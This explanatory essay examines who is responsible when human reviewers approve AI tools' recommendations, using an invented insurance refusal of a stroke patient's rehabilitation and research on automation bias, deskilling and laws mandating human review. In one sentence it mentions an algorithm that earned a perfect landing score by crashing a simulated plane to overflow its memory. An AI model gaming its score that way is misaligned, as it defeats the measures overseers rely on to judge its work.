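# Human Reviewers and Responsibility for Decisions Made with AI

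## What is a human reviewer supposed to be responsible for?

A decision support tool is an AI system that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), describes hospitals that use AI to catch sepsis, governments that use it to help distribute benefits, and armed forces that use it to recommend targets. When a tool only recommends, a person, called the reviewer, must approve, change or reject its output in each case. Lawmakers often treat the reviewer as a guarantee that someone will answer for the outcome. Whether that guarantee holds depends a good deal on what "answer for" means.

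### One wrong refusal

In the United States, for example, health insurers require prior authorization for many treatments, meaning they must agree to pay before the patient receives care. Suppose a patient recovering from a stroke needs three more weeks in a rehabilitation hospital, which the plan should cover under the insurer's own rules. The patient's doctors send a request to the insurer, where a tool from an outside company condenses the medical file into a one-page summary and recommends refusal. The summary omits a therapist's note that the patient cannot yet stand without help. A physician on the insurer's staff, who has about four minutes for each case, reads the summary and signs the refusal. The patient goes home, falls and breaks a hip.

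The patient is invented, but the arrangement is common enough. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large American health insurers in which 84% used AI for some purpose and 37% used it for prior authorization. The physician's signature often has a legal basis too. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from the health policy organisation KFF, describes federal rules that require a health professional to review every refusal based on medical necessity in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older people. Illinois lets only a "clinical peer" refuse care on that ground.

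Mello and colleagues call the worry about such reviews the "toothless human-in-the-loop". A tool that assembles the evidence may give the physician a preconceived idea of the right answer, and insurers may press reviewers to follow the recommendation. Mello and colleagues raise these concerns without measuring either effect, and they say that concrete evidence on how well the tools work remains scarce.

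At least four parties had a hand in the invented refusal:

| Contributor | What they did | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, the company that built the tool | Trained the tool and sold it | That its summaries sometimes omit therapists' notes | The design, the testing, the warnings to buyers |
| Deployer, the insurer | Put the tool into its approval process | Little: it never measured the tool's accuracy | Whether to use the tool, and for which requests |
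| Manager | Set a pace of fifteen cases an hour | That reviewers seldom opened the full file | The pace and the staffing |
| Reviewer, the physician | Signed the refusal | The summary, though the full file was one click away | The result for this patient |

The developer and the manager knew how errors were likely to arise, but only the physician saw this patient's file, and the physician did not know that the tool tended to drop notes.

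### Four senses of "responsible"

The physician's job is to judge whether the care is medically necessary. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, calls this kind of duty role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a post. It proposes asking whether the terms of such a duty are clear, whether the duty suits the context, whether the person can practically carry it out with the support available, and whether it conflicts with the person's other duties. The insurer's physician fares badly on the last two, because four minutes is too short for a stroke patient's file and the duty to get each case right conflicts with the duty to finish fifteen an hour.

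A duty of this kind looks forward. After the fall, someone who asks who was responsible may be asking any of four things.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind of responsibility. Under the test Porter and colleagues adopt, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the outcome. The incomplete summary, the hurried pace and the signature belong to such a set. The developer, the insurer, the manager, the physician and the tool therefore all count as causes, but this does not by itself establish that any of them is to blame.

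A person is morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that a person deserves blame only for falling short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. On the dominant view, AI systems are not moral agents, so the tool itself cannot be morally responsible.

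The physician's responsibility is harder to judge. The note was in the file, but opening every file would have meant missing the target nearly every hour. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. By that standard, the physician keeps some responsibility, though less than a colleague with an hour to spare. Other philosophers argue that cases like this can create a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

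The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question and judge the explanation, and the actor may then face consequences. Without possible consequences, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be formal penalties. He also counts a ruined reputation and the forum's power to block or amend a decision. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. Some philosophers also use "accountability" to mean deserving blame, which is different because people can deserve blame even if no forum ever questions them.

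The insurer's physician does answer to one forum, the manager, who probably asks about speed every week. Other forums review whether a refusal was right, but only when someone challenges it. KFF describes an internal appeal to the insurer and, for people with private coverage, an external review by an independent body. Mello and colleagues report that patients appeal only a small fraction of refusals, and they cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. Patients presumably appeal the refusals that look weakest, so that figure is not an error rate for all refusals, but it suggests that appeals often change the result. Even so, an appeal can correct the decision without anyone asking the physician to explain why they signed the refusal.

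Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. In common law countries, it usually arises from negligence. Porter and colleagues give the elements of negligence as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm within the scope of the duty. An employer can also be vicariously liable, meaning it must pay for a wrong its employee committed.

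Any of these can be present without the others. If the therapist had never written the note and the physician had read the whole file carefully, the signature would still have been a cause of the fall, but hardly anyone would blame the physician. If a court found the physician negligent, the insurer might have to pay even though its directors had done nothing wrong. A medical director who started last week might have to explain the refusal to a regulator. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that people can be accountable because of their position or their ability to explain, without having directly caused the harm. The manager, who knew that reviewers skipped the files, may deserve more blame than anyone, but a patient's appeal concerns the refusal, not the pace of the reviews.

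Liability can also be much smaller than the harm. If the patient's insurance comes from a private employer, a federal statute called ERISA usually governs the claim. Courts have read its provision on denied benefits to let patients recover only those benefits, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Holds That ERISA Preempts State Law Claims Against HMOs*. Under that provision, the patient could recover the cost of three weeks' rehabilitation but nothing for the hip.

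### In, on and out of the loop

The physician is what engineers and lawmakers call a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues define the term as a person involved in one particular decision that an algorithm also helps to make. They usually contrast this with a human on the loop, who oversees the process as a whole, and with humans out of the loop (or "off" it), where the system runs without human involvement or oversight. For example, a company's hiring software might scan every applicant's résumé and video interview and reject some applicants without anyone checking.

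At the insurer, the physician who signs each refusal is in the loop. A medical director who watches the refusal rate and can suspend the tool is on the loop. If the tool sent out refusal letters by itself, with nobody looking, everyone would be out of the loop. The borders between these categories are not sharp. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can step in and change an individual decision as in the loop, including some people whom other writers would place on the loop.

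Whether a tool decides alone or only recommends depends on both the software and how the deployer sets it up. Mello and colleagues think clearly allowable requests are well suited to automation, and the Illinois rule concerns refusals. An insurer could therefore let a tool approve these requests on its own and send each proposed refusal to a physician. The same product would then decide some cases and only make recommendations in others.

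The definition that Crootof and colleagues use does not require the human in the loop to do the job well. A physician who signs whatever appears on the screen is as much in the loop as one who reads every page. They deliberately use a broad definition because laws regularly place people in automated processes without ensuring that those people can do what the law requires of them. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the result. It is meaningful when the reviewer can understand, question and change the result, although statutes define meaningful review in different ways. The insurer's physician has the skill and authority but lacks the time to open the file, and therefore lacks the information in it.

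The definition is also narrow in that it excludes the manager and the developer from the loop, because they shaped thousands of refusals without taking part in any single one.

### Many hands

Thompson wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to what a modern state does, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

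Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She observed that the most conspicuous cause of a mishap is often far from where people made the important decisions. At the insurer, the conspicuous cause is a signature, but the decisions about summaries and pace were made earlier and elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which she found many hands: no single person in a software company controls all of the development, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail where the code does not. Nissenbaum named three more barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

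Machine learning lengthens the chain of people behind a decision. One group frames the task and picks the data, others choose a model and train it many times, someone selects the best-scoring version, and another team monitors it after release. The model they start from may come from a different company. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing harms through such borrowed components as a technical problem that people can solve. With so many people involved, those responsible are hard to find, but that doesn't mean there are none.

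A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she ignored them and missed an overdose setting. Her position was similar to that of the insurer's physician, and blaming her alone would not have fixed the software.

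When many people contribute to a decision, each of them also has an excuse. The physician could say that any other reviewer would have signed the same refusal, and this may well be true. Thompson rejects this excuse because every reviewer could use it, which would leave no one responsible. He would count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been about to do the same thing. He also advises describing outcomes narrowly. It is much easier to name the person who set a four-minute pace than a person responsible for the harm that automated insurance review does in general.

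Thompson does not think blaming individuals is enough. Holding only individuals responsible can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, and holding only the organisation responsible makes all its members equally guilty or equally excused. He concedes that even if blame is divided carefully, the individual faults may add up to less than the damage.

### Nobody, or the wrong person

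People who complain that no one is responsible for an AI-assisted decision may mean that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call it a responsibility void when several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. They distinguish this from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The insurer's case looks fragmented. The manager is responsible for the pace, the developer for a known flaw in the summaries, and the physician, to some degree, for the unopened file. It would be a void only if the developer had tested the tool thoroughly, the pace had been reasonable, and the physician had read everything and still could not have spotted the error.

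The other failure is that some people meet the conditions but somebody else gets the blame. Suppose the insurer dismisses the physician, keeps the four-minute pace, and holds neither the manager nor the developer responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs blame in this way a moral crumple zone. Porter and colleagues stress that while everyone looks at the front-line worker, people and institutions higher up escape blame.

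If the wrong person has been blamed, the remedy is to shift the blame towards those who had the knowledge and the control. Sometimes no such people exist, and blaming the reviewer more only adds an injustice. Both problems can occur at once, when nobody was at fault and the institution punishes the reviewer anyway. Misplaced blame is harder to notice than an absence of responsibility, because someone has signed the form and suffered for it.

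When an AI tool's recommendation is wrong, does a human reviewer's approval ensure that someone with real knowledge and control is accountable for the harm? If not, what would ensure that?

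## Why do laws add a human reviewer, and what goes wrong?

When people fear that an algorithm will decide badly, lawmakers often respond by requiring a person to take part. Crootof and colleagues call this the "slap a human in it" approach, and they can see its appeal. A rule can identify a reviewer as a specific person, and requiring one lets lawmakers show that they have acted, without confronting the companies that build and use the tool. But lawmakers rarely say what the reviewer is there to do. A physician who must sign every insurance refusal might be there to catch errors, explain the decision to the patient, or take the blame, and these purposes require very different working conditions.

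Requirements for human review are spreading. Crootof and colleagues cite Ben Green, who has compiled more than forty policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The Social Science Research Council describes a trend, continuing into 2026, of sector-specific bills with human-in-the-loop provisions, which unions want as protection against job losses. Washington State has passed one that requires a physician's review.

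Who counts as being in the loop depends on how lawmakers define it. An elevator has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a lawmaker who defines the loop to include only the person who signs a refusal leaves out the manager and the developer.

### The law of the loop

Crootof and colleagues use the term "law of the loop" for all the existing rules that affect whether a person takes part in an automated decision and what that person can do. Many of these rules are older than the technology and often affect it by accident.

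Some laws require a human reviewer. In Colorado, when government agencies use facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects, people with training and the authority to alter the result must give those decisions "meaningful human review." The insurer's physician from the stroke case could meet a standard like that, which covers training and authority but not time. Older laws can have the same effect by chance. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so when a tool recommends a drug, one of them must still prescribe it.

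Other laws only encourage having a human reviewer, often through liability. If software suggests a wrong diagnosis and a physician accepts it, the physician is more likely to be liable than the developer, although Crootof and colleagues call the law here uncertain. Developers therefore have a reason to build tools that advise rather than decide. The developer of IDx-DR, one of the few systems that diagnose without a clinician, carries malpractice insurance because it could be liable for a wrong diagnosis. Government agencies have a different reason to involve a person. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that a secret formula for rating their work denied them due process, and such a challenge is harder to win when an official has formally made the decision.

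Law can also discourage human involvement, sometimes just by not requiring it. YouTube removed more than 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, about 5.7 million of them after automated flagging. No law required a person to review them first, and paying people to do so would have been prohibitively expensive. Malpractice law may one day have a similar effect in medicine. The legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau have suggested that once diagnostic tools perform well enough, following them will become the standard of care. A physician who overruled the tool and turned out to be wrong would then be liable. Physicians would remain in the loop, but they would have good reason not to use their own judgment.

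Finally, a law could prohibit people from taking part in a decision. Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban in 2023. The closest example they found was the workers' compensation table, which fixes a payment for each kind of injury and doesn't let officials adjust it.

### Keeping a clinician formally in charge

US rules for medical software can give developers a strong reason to leave the final decision to a human. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and getting a device through its review takes time and money. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the definition of a device if it only supports a clinician's decision. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which alerts staff to a life-threatening reaction to infection, the team worked with regulators to ensure that it counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

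The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29 to replace a version only three weeks old. It is not binding, but it explains how the agency reads the statute. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
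2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient, and does not replace or direct that professional's judgment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

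The agency has loosened its reading of the third criterion. It still holds that a tool which issues one specific output or directive fails that criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a tool may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. The change matters for reviewers because a clinician who receives a single recommendation need only accept it, instead of choosing from a list of options.

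The fourth criterion has more substance. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the output identify missing or unexpected data. It also excludes tools for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check them. Software can qualify if it estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert seems to be for urgent decisions too, so a team in Duke's position would probably find the exemption harder to get today.

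Yet the criterion concerns what the developer intends. As Crootof and colleagues point out, the statute does not require anyone to review anything. The developer keeps its exemption even if a hospital buys the tool for non-urgent decisions and gives its clinicians four minutes for each.

Generative AI is putting some strain on this arrangement. In August, the FDA (2026) opened a consultation on medical devices that use it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's discussion paper proposes grading such devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The trade publication MedTech Dive notes that the paper is not policy. Groups representing hospitals and doctors argued in the consultation that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and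 performance of these devices. According to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), the groups' reason is that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues trace the expectation that a human reviewer will improve matters to 1951, when Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what humans do better and what machines do better. He rated machines better at routine and repetitive tasks, and humans better at improvising. Such lists became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and a US Defense Department handbook still included a version in 1987.

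People can see when a general rule does not fit a particular case, but they are inconsistent. One study found that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. Algorithms are fast and consistent, but they can fail in ways that no person would. One algorithm that was learning to land a simulated plane got a perfect score by crashing it, because the enormous force overflowed the program's memory and registered as a tiny one.

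Such lists can lead people to assume that a person and a machine will each keep their strengths when they work together, and that combining them creates no new problems. Crootof and colleagues call this assumption the MABA-MABA trap. If it were true, a team would have the strengths of both, with the machine taking the routine cases and the person taking the strange ones. This sometimes works. For a while, at least, teams of a human and a chess program beat both humans and programs playing alone.

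The assumption fails because automation changes the person's job. Once a machine does the routine work, the person is left to watch for rare failures, and people are bad at staying alert. Their skills fade from lack of practice. They may also come to trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias. It is also odd to ask people to check a system built to outperform them.

Problems can also arise when information or control passes between a person and software. A self-driving car handles highway curves well but unidentifiable debris badly. People are better at handling surprises, so a designer who assigns each task to whichever does it better will hand control to the driver when debris appears. The driver, who may not have been paying attention, then has only an instant to understand the situation. American safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up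 control less than one second before a crash, which is too little time for a person to handle a surprise better than software.

Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the staff had misleading and incomplete information. A valve had stuck open while an instrument showed it as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Relying on the information in the control room, the staff took actions that uncovered the core, and without those actions there would have been no meltdown. Neither "human error" nor "mechanical failure" fully describes the accident, because the staff's actions and the instruments both contributed to it.

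Something similar may have happened at the insurer. Without the tool, the physician would have had to open the patient's file and might well have found the therapist's note. If the insurer had planned to let the tool refuse care without a physician, it might have tested the tool's summaries first. Instead, the physician relied on the summary and the insurer relied on the physician, so nobody checked the summary or the physician's work.

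Much of the evidence that Crootof and colleagues describe in detail comes from vehicles and reactors, where control passes quickly between machine and person and failures are hard to miss. An insurance physician, by contrast, faces no split-second handover and may never learn that a refusal was wrong. Overtrust and fading skills apply more readily to desk work, though experiments have to measure how strong these effects are. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the failures of such arrangements, also finds that they are often outside the person's control and warns against making the person a scapegoat.

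The list of human strengths that Crootof and colleagues gave in 2023 is also partly out of date. It included reasoning across different subjects and giving reasons. Language models now do both, even if the reasons they give are not always the real ones. This does little to weaken the argument, which does not depend on whether any particular ability belongs to humans or machines. If anything, a better tool makes the reviewer's job harder, because it is difficult to stay alert when errors are rarer.

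In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Meg Leta Jones argues that people and machines are interdependent and that law should treat them that way. Crootof and colleagues draw on her work and reach much the same conclusion, urging lawmakers to regulate the combined system and not just the person in it.

### Nine reasons to have a person there

To regulate the combined system, lawmakers would have to know what they want the person to do. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles but do not regard the list as complete. The last column of the table applies each role to the insurer's physician.

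| Role | Why the person is there | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | The person fixes factual errors, allows for unusual circumstances or counteracts bias. | Finds the therapist's note |
| Resilience | The person takes over or shuts the system down when it malfunctions. | Handles requests by hand when the tool breaks |
| Justificatory | The person gives reasons that make the decision easier to accept or contest. | Explains the refusal to the patient |
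| Dignitary | The person's involvement shows respect for people who might otherwise feel reduced to data. | Considers the patient as an individual |
| Accountability | The person is someone who can bear liability, moral responsibility or censure. | Signs the refusal |
| Stand-in | The person's presence serves as proof that someone has done something about the risks of automation. | Lets the insurer tell regulators that physicians review refusals |
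| Friction | The person slows the system down. | Limits refusals to fifteen an hour |
| Warm body | The person keeps a job that automation might otherwise eliminate. | Stays employed |
| Interface | The person helps others to use the system or understand its results. | Puts the tool's output into plain words |

One person can fill several of these roles at once, and only some of them concern accuracy. Most people think of the corrective role, in which a reviewer can make a large difference. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The comparison is rough because the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but a 44% error rate still makes the review a poor safeguard.

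The justificatory role is easier to fake. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. A person's presence could therefore make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not their stated reasons are the true ones. If the insurer's physician defends a recommendation in writing without knowing how the tool reached it, the explanation the patient receives is a rationalisation.

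People disagree about whether the dignitary role needs a person at all. On the strong view, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats them as an object, however accurate the machine is. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls that view "neo-Luddite". On a weaker view, the human reviewer matters because of what they do, such as listening to an objection or noticing an unusual circumstance. By that standard, a reviewer who spends four minutes on a one-page summary does very little for the stroke patient's dignity.

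### When a reviewer can fairly answer for the result

The accountability role addresses the reasonable fear that organisations will hand difficult decisions to algorithms to avoid responsibility for them. Requiring a person to sign off on a decision makes someone answerable for it.

Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer might rightly be responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Their example is software that presents information for a physician to consider along with everything else. If the physician really has the final say, the physician is also morally and legally responsible for the decision.

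The insurer's physician has too little information and time. The physician does not know that the tool tends to drop notes, and so has no particular reason to open the file.

Whether a reviewer meets these conditions depends largely on other people. The manager controls how much time the reviewer has. The developer knows about the flaw in the summaries. The insurer decides what happens to physicians who overrule the tool too often, which determines how much power physicians have in practice. A physician who signs a decision can fairly be held responsible for it only if all of these people have done their part, and those who haven't are responsible for that failure.

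An organisation can also assign responsibility to a reviewer who meets none of the conditions. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge", because they soak up the legal and moral consequences of a decision they could not really affect. Elish's moral crumple zone is slightly different. It is a person whose blame protects someone or something else, so even a reviewer with ample time and information can be one. Suppose the physician had an hour, knew about the flaw and still failed to open the file. The physician would deserve blame, but if the inquiry ended there, the developer would escape questions about selling a tool with a known defect.

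### When the roles conflict

Many problems with human review come from giving one person conflicting roles. Crootof and colleagues observe that a reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who is there to explain the decision must understand it but need not be able to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, may only need to be present. If a law requires only "a physician's review", the insurer can provide whichever kind of reviewer costs the least.

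If the insurer's regulator wants the physician to correct errors, the physician should open the files of stroke patients and other complicated cases, which might take half an hour each. The insurer will resist because it bought the tool to process requests faster. If the regulator is content with a stand-in, a signature every four minutes can satisfy both sides, and the insurer will feel less pressure to test the tool because a physician reviews every refusal.

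Accountability can also discourage reviewers from correcting the tool's mistakes. If the physician could be disciplined for wrongly overruling the tool, but can defend a wrong decision by pointing to the tool's recommendation, following the tool is safer for the physician. If the physician were instead blamed for every wrongful refusal, they might approve nearly all requests, including those for treatment that would not help the patient.

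Professionals also have an interest in keeping their jobs. Physicians can easily argue that patients need them to catch an AI tool's mistakes. Sometimes that is true, and keeping a physician involved protects both patients and jobs. But Crootof and colleagues warn that the argument can obscure another solution, which is to require the tool to perform better even if some physicians lose their jobs. They would like lawmakers to say openly when they want to protect jobs, so that people can debate that goal on its merits.

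### Should a person decide at all?

Despite these problems, Crootof and colleagues do not argue for or against removing the reviewer. They take no joint position on which decisions people should delegate to machines, partly because the answer depends on the context and partly because, as they admit, they generally cannot agree with each other. Price has argued that medical AI will do tremendous good and that physicians often will not improve on it. Crootof has argued that autonomous weapons will inevitably make mistakes with horrific consequences, and Kaminski that algorithms are not necessarily better than the flawed people they replace. Together they argue only that if lawmakers are going to regulate combinations of people and machines, they should do it more carefully.

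Two other legal scholars do take sides. In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), Frank Pasquale argues that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. He believes that people assisted by AI provide better service than either people or AI alone. Experts have knowledge they cannot fully put into words, so nobody can fully put it into code. He also argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to the way communities govern themselves, and that professionals' wages sustain the spending the economy depends on.

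In *The Law of AI for Good*, a 2022 manuscript that Crootof and colleagues quote, Orly Lobel argues that the law should forbid human intervention where it would "diminish the benefits of automation and risk error and bias". A judge whose sentences depend on football results, for example, might make an accurate system worse.

Much of this disagreement is over the factual question of whether physicians who use a tool make fewer mistakes than the tool alone. If they do, Lobel's condition for a ban is not met. If they make more, Pasquale's argument from better service fails. The answer could easily differ between stroke rehabilitation and routine prescriptions, and it could change as tools improve. Recent progress favours Lobel's position in at least some fields.

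Pasquale's arguments about work would hold even if the tool turned out to be more accurate than the person. Crootof and colleagues object that keeping a job for the sake of the person who holds it puts that person's interests ahead of those of the people the system affects. Saving doctors' jobs may be admirable, but not if the doctors injure more patients. Pasquale could reply that a society with no experts left would have trouble noticing when its machines were wrong. That is a serious reply, but it supports keeping experts somewhere in the system, not necessarily to review every decision.

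A ban would at least make it harder to blame the wrong person. If the law forbade the insurer's physician to intervene, nobody could plausibly hold the physician responsible for the refusal, and people would have to look to the insurer and the developer instead. But nobody could then step in for the stroke patient before the refusal took effect. Whether a ban is worth that loss depends on how often reviewers correct the tool's mistakes, and the insurer in this case never measured how often its tool was wrong, with or without a physician.

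## Can reviewers catch the errors of an AI tool?

A reviewer removes errors by correcting wrong recommendations and adds errors by overturning right ones. People who argue for human review usually consider only the corrections. When the tool is accurate, a reviewer can easily add more errors than they remove.

### The break-even point

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the wrong ones, which is 15, and lets 35 through. The reviewer also overturns 2% of the 950 right ones, which creates 19 new errors. That leaves 54 errors, four more than the tool would have made alone. The reviewer is still not obviously bad at the job, because they are fifteen times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one.

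Call the tool's error rate e, the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches c, and the share of right ones the reviewer overturns f. For each recommendation, review removes ce errors on average and adds f(1 − e). It therefore lowers the total only if

c > f(1 − e)/e

In the example the right-hand side is 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 38%. The reviewer would have to catch 19 of the 50 mistakes just to break even. The threshold climbs steeply as the tool improves:

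| Tool's error rate | Catch rate needed if the reviewer overturns 2% of right recommendations |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | Impossible |

At an error rate of 1%, even a reviewer who caught all ten mistakes would introduce about twenty new ones. So a reviewer who is useful this year may do harm next year only because the developer has improved the tool. Conversely, almost any review would improve on a system as inaccurate as Michigan's MIDAS.

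The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. The insurer's physician reviews proposed refusals, so each error they catch would have wrongly denied a patient care, and each error they add makes the plan pay for care it need not cover. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as an unnecessary payment, the required catch rate falls from 38% to 9.5%. A reviewer could then add more errors than they catch and still do more good than harm.

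Applying the condition requires knowing how often the tool is wrong, and reviewers are badly placed to find out. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before it had been independently evaluated. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time, and a single patient's case doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

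### Why people miss errors

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. In both cases, the reviewer relies on the output instead of examining the case. The physician who refused the stroke patient made an error of omission by overlooking the therapist's note, which the summary did not point to.

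Reviewers can do worse with an AI tool than without one when the tool misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is plausible because a reader who expects a prompt treats its absence as reassurance.

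Vigilance declines for a different reason. Checking takes effort, and with a good tool it almost never finds anything, so each fruitless check makes the next one seem less worthwhile. At fifteen cases an hour and an error rate of 5%, the insurer's physician would meet a wrong recommendation about every 80 minutes. At 1%, it would be about once in a working day. In interviews by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, one regular user of AI described checking a system's work at first, and then, once it was clearly doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a related "approval fatigue" in people who must repeatedly give an AI agent permission to continue. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, such as writing a program or booking tickets.)

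Even a brief look at an answer can cause anchoring. A person who sees an answer before forming their own tends to start from it and adjust too little. The insurer's physician, shown a refusal, asks whether anything is wrong with it rather than whether this patient needs three more weeks of rehabilitation. That question is narrower, and a one-page summary can seem to settle it.

Loss of skill through lack of practice is the slowest of these processes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation, because it leaves operators least prepared when the machine fails and they must step in. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose hospitals introduced software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the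 software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain some of that drop, since the examinations were not randomized.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of a similar tool. The experienced ones found sizeable polyps in 28.3% of patients beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The inexperienced ones improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool. After it was removed, their rate returned to where it had started, once adjusted for differences between patients. They had also gained many months of practice, which could have hidden some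 loss of skill. Deskilling is a plausible worry, but the evidence so far is one study that found it and this one, which did not.

### Physicians given wrong advice

The cleanest way to measure whether reviewers catch an AI tool's errors is to insert known errors into its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

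Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. This score averages all six cases, but both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the whole gap came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the tool, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

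Physicians in the trial still made many errors after 20 hours of training. The course may have helped, though. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no group of untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

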